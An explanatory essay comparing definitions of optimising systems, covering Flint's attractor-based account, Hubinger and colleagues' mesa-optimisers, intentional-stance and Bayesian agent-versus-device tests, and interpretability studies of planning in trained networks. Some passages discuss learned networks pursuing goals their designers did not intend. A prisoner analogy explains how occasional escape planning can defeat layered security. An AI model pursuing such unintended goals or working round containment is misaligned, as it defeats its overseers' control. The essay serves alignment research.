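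A satellite is not an optimising system, because if we push it, it stays in its new orbit. Nor are billiard balls bouncing around a table, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. (When a reader suggested that the target could be any arrangement in which the balls are still, Flint agreed that the table would then qualify. The verdict therefore depends on which target we have in mind.)

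Flint's test is whether a system recovers after a disturbance with every part still in place, whereas the removal test is about what we would lose without some part. To apply Flint's test to a house with a thermostat, we could open a window until the room falls to 12 degrees, close it, and see whether the room returns to 20. Because the thermostat stays in place, we don't have to decide whether the family would have worked the heater by hand without it.

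Flint also contrasts his account with Yudkowsky's, which measures how improbable the final configuration is. A shuffled pack of cards that happens to come out in perfect order scores about 226 bits of optimisation power on Yudkowsky's measure, but if we shuffle the pack again, nothing will put it back in order.

### Computing the square root of two

Flint's first example is a short program that finds √2 by gradient descent, which means repeatedly taking a small step downhill on some function. The function here is

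f(x) = (x² − 2)²

It is never negative, and it is zero when x is √2. Its slope is 4x(x² − 2), so with a step size of 0.001 the rule is

next x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The program starts with an estimate of 1, where the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The estimates keep rising, and after about 1,300 steps the slope is so close to zero that the program stops.

Suppose that after 500 steps someone overwrites the estimate with 3. The slope there is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimate keeps falling from there. The program takes about 1,800 steps in all and still gives 1.41421356. Flint points out that this is unusual. An ordinary program will usually crash or give a wrong answer if we overwrite a variable it is using.

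Flint gives the basin of attraction as every number the variable can hold, which is too broad. If we overwrite the estimate with −1, the program goes to −√2. With 0, the slope is zero and the program stops at once. With 100, the next estimate is about −3,900, and the estimates grow in magnitude until the program fails. The program still reaches √2 from any positive number up to about 15. The definition allows a basin to have an edge, but we have to work out where the edge is.

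A later review of the essay argued that the third part of the definition is redundant. If a system's future depends only on its present configuration, a disturbance just moves it to a different configuration, and the system will still head for the target as long as that configuration is in the basin. For the program, overwriting the estimate with 3 is the same as starting from 3. The review is right about a single disturbance, but repeated disturbances can keep a system from reaching the target. If someone resets the estimate to 1 every ten steps, it will never get past 1.04.

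The reviewer also noted that the idea is not especially new. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time by a fixed rule) call such a target an attractor. Flint acknowledges the connection, and his contribution is mostly the proposal that we should think of optimisation this way.

### A ball, a robot and a tree

Flint describes optimising systems by three qualities. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can survive, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how far we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it acts on. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target while leaving it just as effective.

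A ball in a valley is a weak optimising system. If we move it or push it, it still rolls to the bottom. It won't get past a barrier, though, and it won't roll at all if we cut it into a cube. No microscopic change will make it roll somewhere else.

Adding a robot designed to move the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. It also makes the system more dualistic, with the robot as the engine and the ball as the object. But the robot introduces new weaknesses. Changing a single bit in its memory might disable it, whereas hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling. Another small change, such as reversing a sign in its code, might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint sees a continuous range of systems between the lone ball and the capable robot, so he treats optimisation as a matter of degree.

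A tree is robust without being dualistic. It tends to grow to its full size from a seed or a sapling, and it may sprout a new trunk if we cut it off at the base. Its DNA is a poor candidate for the engine, because every cell has a copy and damaging a few makes little difference. DNA also does nothing without the rest of the cell, which needs water and sugar from the rest of the tree. Natural selection explains how such trees came to exist, but it isn't what makes this one grow. To give the tree a different target, such as leaves of another shape, we would have to change the genes in all its cells at once. Flint therefore places the tree's retargetability between the ball's and the robot's.

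The effect of a change also depends on where we make it. We can retarget a thermostat by turning its dial, or by tampering with its sensor so that it reads three degrees too low, which makes the room three degrees too warm. If we fit a stronger heater, it just runs less of the time. One of Flint's readers suggested that agents are typically easier to retarget through their senses than through the devices they act with.

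### The verdicts on the cap and the liver

For the bottle cap, the configurations are the possible positions of the water molecules. The basin and the target are the same set, the configurations in which the water is in the bottle. The water therefore stays where it is, like the molecules of a rock on a beach, rather than moving from a larger set to a smaller one. Disturbing the system leads to the same conclusion, since a molecule that we move outside has no tendency to return.

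Requiring the basin to be larger than the target correctly excludes the bottle cap, but one reader worried that it would also exclude anything whose goal is to preserve the status quo. His example was a highly capable AI that wants to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and stops caring once someone has disturbed it. Its basin and target are also the same, even though it might do a great deal of steering. We might still be able to count it as an optimiser if we describe more of its surroundings. If the AI reliably deals with burglars, the room tends to move from configurations with a burglar at the window to configurations without one, while the chess set stays in place. The cap, by contrast, does nothing about a hole in the bottle.

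In the liver example, Flint takes the system to be the man together with the whole economy. The man can overcome a fair range of obstacles to making money, so the whole is an optimising system, and his liver is necessary for it. But Flint says we can't expect to identify which part is doing the optimising. We wouldn't ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting, and a car's fuel pump isn't its "engine of locomotion" just because the car won't go without it. He recommends asking only about the whole system, not whether the liver is an optimiser.

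Filan replied that a liver clearly *is* an optimiser, since it reliably performs various tasks and helps keep the body stable. He had meant to ask whether it optimises its owner's income, and his answer was no. Flint's account can accommodate the first claim if we redraw the system as the liver and the blood, which recover together after a heavy meal. But it gives no answer about income, so it can't support Filan's "no". The removal test gives the wrong answer to that question, and giving none is an improvement only if the question really has no answer.

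### Does the definition count too much?

The contributor whose own definition relied on changing a system's goal offered several counterexamples to Flint's. Bread in a toaster ends up toasted or burnt however we rearrange it. A rocket set to burn all its fuel ends up with none, wherever we put it. Two chemicals that react completely turn into a third from a wide range of starting mixtures. An animal starving in a place without food ends up with almost no body fat, whatever it weighed at the start, so it seems to be part of an optimising system for thinness even though it is desperately searching for something to eat.

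Flint answered similar objections about a rotting leaf and a hot rock that cools to the temperature of the air. In these cases entropy increases, and high-entropy states make up nearly all the possible configurations, so the target is almost as big as the basin. For example, there are vastly more arrangements of the molecules in which the rock and the air are at about the same temperature than arrangements in which the rock is hotter. He says the same about the universe as a whole, which is moving towards maximum disorder but is at most an extremely weak optimising system.

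This answer also excludes things Flint wants to include. As a ball comes to rest in a valley, its energy warms the ground, and there are far more ways to spread that energy among the molecules than to keep it in a rolling ball. Another reader generalised the point to any closed system. When a mushroom grows in a sealed box of soil, the entropy in the box still goes up, so if we count every molecule, the target is never smaller than the basin, even though the mushroom seems as good an example as a tree.

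If we instead count only the position of the ball, the critic can count only the colour of the toast or the reading on the rocket's fuel gauge, and those examples apply again. The definition doesn't determine which features of a system matter, so something else must.

We can even make the basin as large as we like. Suppose we add ten switches to a device and have it turn them all off at every step. The switches have 1,024 possible settings and only one is in the target, so the basin is now 1,024 times larger relative to the target, though the device is no better at anything useful. The reader who raised this problem suggested choosing the simplest description of the system, but thought that observers with different ideas of simplicity would still disagree.

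Flint proposes two changes to deal with a related worry, that everything eventually runs down. We could assume a source of power outside the system, or say that a system optimises up to a certain time. With these changes, a warm house would still qualify even though its boiler will eventually fail. But so would the toaster, which uses outside power and needs only two minutes to finish.

The *draft introduction to optimization* instead accepts the odd examples, treating optimisation as weaker than agency and agents as a more dangerous subclass of optimisers. On this view, the direction of a system can be the opposite of the goal of something in it. The starving animal's whole situation tends towards thinness, while the animal itself is after food. This is consistent, but it means that we can't infer anything about what the animal is trying to do from finding an optimising system.

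The review of Flint's essay argued that its account of optimisation leaves out learning. An agent that learns can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If we ignore this, the reviewer argued, a study of the risks from optimisation would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for very different remedies from those for AI.

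Another reader asked whether a galaxy with a big black hole in the middle is a system that optimises for a really big black hole. For matter close enough to fall in, it seems to be, since a gas cloud that we push aside may well fall in anyway. A distant star is more like the satellite, and stays in whatever orbit we push it into. A defender can add that the galaxy has very little retargetability, because no tiny change would make it collect matter somewhere else, and so it belongs near the ball on Flint's scale, however large it is. That reply seems fair, though it relies on retargetability, which Flint uses to describe optimising systems but doesn't require of them.

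### Goals without a limit and solvers without a path

Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target configurations, since at any speed she will try to go faster. *The ground of optimization* contains a similar case. Flint remarks that the bank balance of the man in the liver example has no upper limit, so it climbs continuously without reaching a fixed point.

We can fix this by ranking the configurations instead of dividing them into targets and the rest. We need something like a ranking anyway to say whether a system that hasn't reached a target is getting closer. *Order-theoretic optimization* uses two orderings, one of the system's states and one of moments in time. Dovetail, the research group behind this work, calls something an optimising system if it moves up a given ordering of its possible states over time. The traveller then counts as an optimising system as long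 as she keeps accelerating.

But any path goes up some ordering, because, as the *draft introduction to optimization* concedes, we can declare whatever path a system followed to be the ranking. This is the same problem as the brick's contrived goal. Flint's emphasis on disturbances partly protects against it. If we rank the configurations of a billiard table by the order in which the balls passed through them, and then nudge one ball, the balls will soon be in configurations that the ranking doesn't include.

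A further objection is that Flint's definition requires a process that takes time, while a problem such as "find the lowest point of this curve" can be stated without mentioning time. A program could find the lowest point of x² − 6x + 11 by algebra, setting the slope, 2x − 6, to zero to get the answer 3. Most people would call this an optimisation program, but it does not make a series of guesses, and if we change the 6 to an 8 during the calculation, it gives the answer 4 and never recovers.

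Flint conceded that his definition doesn't match the ordinary use of the word in such cases. He pointed out that they are rarer than one might think, because people mostly use iterative methods to solve large systems of equations. Some of these methods correct an error introduced halfway through, whereas in the direct method taught at school the error grows. Flint was interested in processes that keep driving the world towards a target despite interference. He considered them central to AI and agency, and didn't mind if "optimising system" was only roughly the right name for them.

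The objector was not satisfied, because methods that do iterate often do so only on small subproblems and then combine the results without iterating. If an AI worked like this, the goals of its iterative parts might differ from the goal of the whole. Another participant tried to fit the algebra program into the definition by taking the basin to be every number that might be in the output register when the program starts. The program replaces any of them with 3. But so does a program that only prints 3, so this choice of basin would count almost every program that gives an answer as an optimiser.

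### The Go player and her backup

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan says he counts as optimising to win under Flint's definition, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

The player's opponent is also part of the system, and he is trying to bring about a different result. If he is much weaker than she is, the room tends towards her victory, and she will probably recover if we move a few stones to her disadvantage. If he is a champion who beats her 90 times in 100, the room tends towards her defeat, and he is the one who recovers from such changes. She may be thinking just as hard in both games. The account therefore describes who is likely to win, not what each person is trying to do.

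Shin's presence no longer makes the player an optimiser for losing, as it did in the removal test. If anything, it makes the room more robust, because the player's side can now win even if she falls asleep. But this result describes the whole room, and we learn little about the player from it. We can see this by putting someone else in her chair, with the same invented win rates as before.

| In the chair | Win rate without Shin | Win rate with Shin behind the chair |
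|---|---|---|
| The player | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Someone fast asleep | 0 | 0.98 |

With Shin there, the room with the sleeper is the more reliable optimising system for winning. Someone who knew only that the room tends towards victory and recovers from disturbances could not tell whether the person in the chair was playing or asleep. So Filan goes further than the definition when he claims that it counts the player himself as optimising. The definition avoids the wrong answer about the player because it applies only to the room as a whole.

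Flint would presumably reply that we shouldn't expect an answer, as with the liver. That is much harder to accept here, because a liver is just one of several organs a man can't live without, whereas the player, unlike the sleeper, is choosing her moves in order to win. We would like an account of optimisers to include this obvious difference.

One possible test, based on duality, identifies the optimiser as the part that we can't damage without ruining the system, while the system corrects damage to everything else. This picks out the player only when Shin is absent, because with Shin there the system corrects damage to the player as readily as damage to the board. The reader who considered this idea gave a counterexample that doesn't involve a master behind a chair. A well-built AI should keep working when one of its servers fails or a disk loses some data, and it would be strange if that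 made it less of an optimiser.

### Putting the parts back

One proposal keeps Flint's definition for whole systems and uses it to define what a part does. A task consists of an environment and a set of target configurations. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment turns the environment into an optimising system for those targets. The object solves the task better if the system reaches a target configuration faster and survives more disturbances.

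This test gives good results for simple devices. Adding a thermostat to a house with a boiler makes a system that returns to 20 degrees, so the thermostat solves the task. Adding a cap to an open bottle only makes the water stay where it is, so the cap does not. But adding a healthy liver to a man who lacks one and is otherwise ready to work makes him and the economy an optimising system for his income. Adding a black hole to a galaxy has a similar effect on the matter near it. If the environment already contains Shin, it is an optimising system without the Go player, so she adds nothing. This is the removal test with robustness in place of the score, and it has the same problems with livers and backups.

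Dovetail's wiki instead reserves "optimizer" for a region to which we can attribute a system's optimisation. Altair, who currently writes the whole wiki, says in *About this wiki* that its statements about optimisation are opinions. According to *Optimizer*, if two states of the world differ only in one region and only one of them leads to optimisation, this is good evidence that the optimisation belongs to that region. The same page warns that, on most definitions, a system can undergo optimisation without containing any "thing" that does it.

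It also includes the caveat that one could construct cases in which changing any single part of the state still leads to optimisation, but changing any larger collection of parts does not. The Go room is close to such a case, because only putting both the player and Shin to sleep would ruin their side's chances. The optimisation therefore belongs to the region containing both of them, not to either alone, even though only one of them is playing.

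The wiki makes another suggestion that may work better. A region can stop being an optimiser if we move it or change its surroundings, and the amount of change it can withstand might measure its robustness. We could try the player in a thousand different clubs. In nearly all of them, no master is waiting behind her chair, and her side does far better with her than with a sleeper. The liver, transplanted into a thousand different people, would have no such consistent effect on their bank balances. But the result depends on which clubs we choose. If every club in the sample has a master in attendance, as every airliner has a second pilot, the player again gets no credit.

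### Optimising systems in the Game of Life

Some researchers have tried to make such comparisons exact in Conway's Game of Life, where nothing marks off an agent from its surroundings. They take a finite pattern of live cells, p, as the agent and a whole board, c, as its context. They then cut a hole in the context and put the pattern in it. By default, the hole covers the pattern's live cells and a border one cell wide. The definition of robustness is:

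p is robust for a property P within a set of contexts C if and only if, for every c in C, the board with p placed in c eventually has the property P.

The more contexts C contains and the more demanding P is, the more the pattern resembles an optimiser. The contexts can include later disturbances, such as a glider that hits the pattern after a hundred steps.

Flint's examples have counterparts here. The block of four cells is like the bottle cap, because it stays in place but achieves nothing more specific, and is easy to destroy. A glider is like the satellite, because a collision can change its direction and it won't return to its old path. The counterpart of the ball in the valley is a pattern called an eater, which absorbs a glider that runs into it and ends up alone on the board. The researchers also imagine a mobile eater that searches for other patterns to consume, like the robot that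 helps the ball along.

Real eaters are more limited than this suggests. An ordinary one absorbs gliders only if they arrive along a particular diagonal, and a larger version, Eater 2, covers four neighbouring diagonals. Most patterns fall apart if anything touches them. When the researchers published their definitions in 2021, an enthusiast for the game told them that nobody knew whether any pattern could recover no matter which single cell was changed.

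They define retargetability in the same terms. A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change produces a pattern that is robust for that goal within the same contexts. For example, rotating a glider gun lets it fire into any of the board's four quadrants. A pattern that works as a general-purpose computer can pursue many goals if we change its input. But the context can change the input too, so it may easily divert such a pattern from its goal. The researchers suspect that robustness and retargetability are often in tension for this reason.

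Their first version counted the empty board as an optimising system, because one or two stray live cells on it soon die. They withdrew this when they realised that stray cells in the empty space around *any* finite pattern die too, so every pattern would count. One reader saw no harm in that, as long as we can separate systems that don't affect each other. If two planets 20 light years away are about to collide, the universe tends towards their collision whatever people do on Earth, and we can study the planets and the people separately. This seems right for distant planets, but we can't separate the Go player from Shin in this way, because Shin is watching every move.

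The same problem affects their definition of a basin of attraction as the largest set of contexts within which a pattern is robust for a property. They gave the eater's basin as the boards that contain only gliders heading towards it. Another reader objected that this is far from the largest set, because many other patterns die out by themselves and also leave the eater alone on the board. The eater is robust in those contexts without doing anything. To credit it only with the gliders it absorbs, we have to ask what would have happened on each board if the eater had not been there.

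## Accounts by internal search

Some researchers think that whether a system is an optimiser depends on how it works inside. The Go player, for example, differs from someone asleep in her chair in what goes on in her head.

Filan thinks of agency as a mechanical fact of this kind. His model for a definition is the way we recognise gradient ascent, the uphill counterpart of the gradient descent in Flint's square-root program. Each step adds s × slope to x, and if s is small, this raises the function by roughly s × slope², which is never negative. For example, the function −(x − 3)² has its peak at 3 and a slope of −2(x − 3), so

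next x − 3 = (1 − 2s) × (x − 3)

Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the peak when s = 0.1 but doubles that distance when s = 1.5, so with the larger value the program moves away from the peak even though its code is almost the same.

We can reach both verdicts without running the program. Filan wanted to do the same for trained neural networks but knew of no definition that allowed it. A network is much harder to read than a line of algebra, and a general definition also has to specify what to look for.

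### Searching for what scores high

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Evan Hubinger and four colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A chess program that follows each legal move a few turns ahead and scores the resulting positions is a clear example. The process that trains a neural network is another, because it searches through settings of the network's parameters for ones that do well on a given measure. If the trained network also searches in this way, they call it a mesa-optimiser.

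Hubinger and colleagues use the bottle cap to distinguish a thing's purpose from its goal. The cap has a purpose because its designer searched through possible tools for one that would keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal because it doesn't run a search itself. They say much the same about image-classifying networks, which training selects for making few errors but which generally don't optimise anything themselves.

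The liver also fails the definition, because it responds to the blood through chemical feedback without comparing alternative recipes for proteins, and nothing in it represents a bank balance. The definition therefore correctly implies that the liver does not optimise its owner's income. However, it also rules out every other goal, including keeping the blood stable, whereas Filan thinks a liver clearly is an optimiser for tasks of that sort. A thermostat fails too, because it also responds through feedback without comparing alternatives.

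The Go player counts as an optimiser on this account because she considers several moves, imagines the replies and picks the line that seems most likely to win. She does this whether or not Shin is in the room, so we don't have to decide whom to hold fixed, as we did when we treated her case as preemption. A chip that would stop her from adapting to new rules also makes no difference, as long as it never activates. The account also gives a sensible verdict on Soto's Alice, who unknowingly destroys paintings by pressing a button. Her goal is more paintings, because she presses the button expecting that result.

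Under this definition, a system no longer has to succeed to count as an optimiser. A player who searches hard and loses every game is an optimiser for winning, and so is a chess program whose screen is broken. Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, distinguished solvers from systems that steer, and this definition fits the solvers. A linear program solver qualifies if it moves from one candidate answer to a better one. Hubinger and colleagues exclude any model that has only learned the correct output for each input separately, however well it steers. To capture steering, the definition would also have to require that the system searches for what to do and that the result controls what it does.

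### Why not judge by behaviour?

Hubinger defended the definition on Filan's podcast, AXRP. He imagined training a network on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. One possible network learns to find the exit, and another learns to find the arrow. Both do equally well in training, but they go to different places in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle. Behaviour in training also can't distinguish a network that searches for a route from one that follows a collection of rules. Hubinger argued that we have to know what each network looks like inside to predict which one training will produce, since training may favour simpler mechanisms.

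Filan replied that training selects mostly on behaviour and people knew very little about the insides of networks, so behaviour might be easier to predict. Hubinger agreed about the facts but thought they did not settle the choice between the two networks.

This is a good argument against relying on behaviour in training, but a weaker one against behavioural definitions in general, because the networks do behave differently in the larger maze. A critic of the 2019 paper pointed out that an internal objective may be a poor guide to behaviour in new situations. If a network plans with a learned model of the world, and that model is wrong about the new maze, we can't predict where the network will go just from knowing that it is searching for the exit. One of the paper's authors answered that we can at least use the internal account to work out where to expect such a failure.

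### Do people have explicit objectives?

Matthew Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, objected that humans don't meet the definition, although they are supposed to be the standard example. He thinks people usually consider at most three or four alternatives when they make a decision, so the decision depends mostly on the habits and hunches that suggest those alternatives. He also sees little reason to think that the brain then compares them using an explicit objective.

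One commenter replied that the objective might be stored in the connections of some network in the brain. Barnett answered that information is explicit only if one can easily extract it, and he predicted that extracting a coherent objective from a human brain would be very difficult. But by that definition, people could come to count as optimisers just because brain scanners improved, even if people themselves stayed the same. It seems more sensible to call an objective explicit if some identifiable part of the system scores the candidates. Whether the brain has such a part is a question for neuroscience.

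People also spend only some of their time planning. Filan asked on AXRP whether he was an optimiser when he jumped at a loud noise or followed his calendar. Hubinger answered that comparing all options before every movement would take far too much computation, but that people use careful planning to change their habits. He counts humans as optimisers, though not as a central example.

Another of Barnett's commenters imagined a prisoner who spends one hour a day working on an escape and the other 23 reading, exercising and talking to friends. If the prison has five layers of security, each 90 per cent reliable, a prisoner who would leave only if he happened to find the way open has a one in 100,000 chance of getting past all five. The one who plans for an hour a day may arrange for all five to fail together. For the prison's architect, he is much more like a man who thinks of nothing but escape,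 even though his days look almost the same as the other prisoners'.

The example shows that a system's searching can matter even if the system doesn't search all the time. It is less helpful for understanding skill that doesn't involve search. In a fast game, the Go player may play the first move that comes to mind and still beat a beginner who calculates for ten minutes. If only a search in progress counts, the beginner is an optimiser but the Go player isn't.

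Barnett's own example is a small network that learns to collect keys in a simple game. It moves towards a key if it sees one and otherwise follows the wall. It needs no internal search, yet it would keep collecting keys competently even where its programmers wanted something else. Barnett concluded that people worried about such failures should not limit their attention to systems that search. Hubinger's co-author Vladimir Mikulik, who posts as vlad m, later thought that "mesa-optimisation" was the wrong name and that he would probably choose "learned goal-directedness" instead.

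A defender can fairly answer that a definition of optimisers need not cover everything dangerous. But the key collector is also a problem for anyone who thinks that optimisers are systems that steer, because it steers itself towards keys about as well as a simple planner would. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

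### What counts as a search?

Barnett concedes that his network makes one selection. Its last layer scores each of the four possible moves, and the network takes the highest-scoring one. If picking the largest of four numbers is a search, then a great many networks that choose actions are optimisers. If it isn't, we need a threshold somewhere between four numbers and the millions of positions a chess program examines. One of the 2019 paper's authors was unsure about networks that predict the total reward each action will lead to and choose the highest, since those predictions look rather like a stored objective.

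The algebra program that finds a curve's lowest point has an objective but compares no candidates, so it fails both this definition and Flint's. Natural selection tries out a vast number of variants, but it also fails this definition because nothing in nature contains a formula for fitness. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless compare natural selection to training a network, while warning that the analogy would not hold up under close scrutiny.

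Even when a program clearly does search, its objective may not be obvious. On AXRP, Filan described a maze program written by an incompetent programmer. A function named "my_utility" gives the length of a path, and another named "my_maximizer" is supposed to find the path with the highest utility but finds the one with the lowest, so the program finds the shortest path. Going by the names, its objective is a long path and it is terrible at finding one. Hubinger said that its objective is really a short path, because that is what the mechanism selects.

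He is surely right about this program. But if we always take the objective to be whatever the search selects, no program can search badly. Filan's buggy chess program would count as searching perfectly for slightly odd moves. We have to treat some departures from an objective as mistakes, and the definition doesn't specify which.

### Would training produce a searcher?

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when it would. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation power and has to spread them over N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f of those bits on producing a network that searches, and the search then supplies x bits in whatever situation the network meets. Each situation gets

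(P − f) ÷ N + x

Suppose training has 1,000 bits (P) to divide equally among N situations. Building a network that searches uses 300 of those bits (f), but search then adds 10 bits (x) in each situation. With 10 situations, the searching network gets 80 bits in each, and a network that doesn't search gets 100. With 100 situations, the searching network gets 17 and the other gets 10. In general, the searching network gets more when N is greater than f ÷ x, which is 30 here, so training in varied surroundings should favour search.

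*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that search uses computation and memory that the network could have used for a better policy. This does not rule out that training produces other kinds of inner optimisation, such as control. When Filan asked how many existing networks were mesa-optimisers, Hubinger said he had no idea but guessed that most were not. He added that nobody could look inside them well enough to tell.

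### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers can now tell in a few cases whether a system searches internally. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of it. From the network's internal activity, they could predict, square by square, where it would later move and push boxes. These predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the network had to wait before moving.

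To test whether the routes affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues altered the network's activity to favour a longer path in 200 specially designed levels. With alterations to the last layer, the network solved the level by the longer path 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random alterations of similar size. This network comes close to meeting Hubinger's definition. The evidence that it evaluates routes is weaker, consisting of examples in which it drops a bad route for a better one. The experiments also did not locate a stored objective.

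The chess engine Leela Chess Zero contains a network that can propose a good move without the engine's usual search. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activity on one square at a time with its activity from a slightly altered position. They found that replacing the activity on squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play.

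The network doesn't always play the move that this look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but the last layers shifted the output towards safer moves. Altering the network's activity to counter this shift recovered the solution in 71.7 per cent of them. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong moves in these puzzles.

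Language models can also write out a search that has little influence on their choice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, analysed 9,696 pieces of written reasoning by 14 models playing four-in-a-row. The next moves that the models considered helped predict their choices, but the replies and counter-replies they wrote about did not. A formula that ignored everything beyond the next move predicted each model's play better than one that used the whole search. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than these and may plan differently.

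Experimenters often test whether part of a network matters by deleting it. This is a small-scale removal test and can go wrong in the same way. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone, three components help the model to supply "Mary". When all three are deleted, eight other components compensate, so the right name's lead over the wrong one falls only from 2.57 to 2.29, and the three would seem almost irrelevant from this test alone.

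Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like a useless component if each component is measured only in the intact network. Their method deletes the main components first, then checks which others have become more important. It ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen other component about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best intact-network method they tried. When they deleted the main components and held the backups at their normal activity, the correct name's lead fell sharply because the backups could not compensate.

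However, the backups may not be as idle as Shin. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually weakened the main signal in four newer models as they judged statements true or false. Of the 81 smaller units tested, 68 responded roughly linearly, with no point at which a backup switched on. Most of these units had a restraining effect that eased as the signal weakened. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates this easing from other compensation in the larger GPT-2 XL. With ten components deleted, parts of the network outside the known restraining ones supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 points of recovery.

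Ahmad and colleagues could also use the network's stored weights to partly predict, before running it, which units would respond most strongly (rank correlation 0.73). Filan had this kind of inspection in mind, but it shows how strongly two parts interact, not whether the network is an optimiser.

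## Accounts by predictive usefulness

On some accounts, a system is an optimiser if supposing that it has a goal predicts its behaviour better, or more briefly, than any other description. For example, someone who supposes that a Go player wants to win and knows the rules can guess, without examining her brain, that she will defend a group of stones under attack.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method of prediction the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it would believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. In the physical stance, we instead use the laws of physics and what a thing is made of to predict what it will do.

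*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that Dennett counted only things for which we *need* the intentional stance to make reliable and extensive predictions. He was answering the objection that we can take this stance towards anything. For example, we could predict a lectern's behaviour perfectly by saying that it wants to stay at the front of the hall and believes that it is already there. People meet Dennett's condition, but the lectern doesn't, because physics predicts its behaviour at least as well.

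Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* makes this more exact with two conditions. The first is that stating a system's goal and power must shorten the total description of events. Suppose a car trip could end at any of 1,024 places, all equally likely as far as we know. Describing where 20 trips ended takes 200 bits. We could instead use 20 bits to say that there is a driver with a goal, 10 to name the airport as the goal, and 5 to say how reliably he gets there. If he always arrives, these 35 bits describe where all 20 trips ended. For a single trip, the same description would be 25 bits longer than just naming the place.

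This condition rules out many contrived goals. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, a mind might have wanted exactly that sequence, but specifying that goal takes 30 bits, as many as describing the flips themselves, so positing it saves no bits.

The second condition is that no description that leaves out optimisation is better. If a coin lands heads 100 times in a row, "the coin always lands heads" and "the coin wants to land heads" both shorten the description a great deal, but the first is simpler. Yudkowsky expects explanations based on goals to be more useful than mechanical ones when disturbances make a system's individual steps unpredictable but leave a narrow final outcome predictable.

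His example in *Belief in Intelligence* resembles the taxi passenger's situation. A friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know, and he can't predict the turns but is confident they will arrive. If he thought left, right and straight on were equally likely at each of ten junctions, and only one route led to the airport, he would put the chance of arriving at one in 59,049. He is confident because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way.

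One commenter objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable hole. Another replied that if we know the chances of the ball going left or right at each point, we can work out that it will reach the bottom, whereas knowing the chances of each of a chess champion's moves doesn't tell us that he will win. This is true if the chances only reflect a spectator's ignorance. If we knew exactly how likely he and his opponent were to make each move in every position, we could calculate his chance of winning without mentioning what he wants. The difference is that spectators can get these probabilities for a pinball machine but not for a champion.

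A third commenter saw nothing remarkable in the airport example, because all control systems behave like this. We can predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20 degrees without knowing when it will switch the heating on, which depends on the weather and the number of people in the room. This seems right, but the thermostat is a borderline case because its switching rule is about as simple as its goal.

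### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the two stances into competing hypotheses about a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can record. A device hypothesis directly gives the probability of each output after each possible history. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal and an error rate, ε. It predicts that the system will choose one of the best actions for that goal with probability 1 − ε, and some other action with probability ε.

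The observer gives each device hypothesis a weight and averages the probabilities they assign to the observed behaviour. She does the same for the agent hypotheses. If she starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

If the agent hypotheses make the behaviour nine times as probable as the device hypotheses do, the system has a 90 per cent probability of being an agent.

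On this account, three of Dennett's examples invite the intentional stance to different degrees. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola, so physics does better. For a thermostat, "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers, far longer than "it wants to win", so the network strongly invites the intentional stance, whether or not it searches internally.

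Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses predict the triangle's next move from its last move and the contents of the square in front of it. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each family of hypotheses assigns to the triangle's path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

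| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

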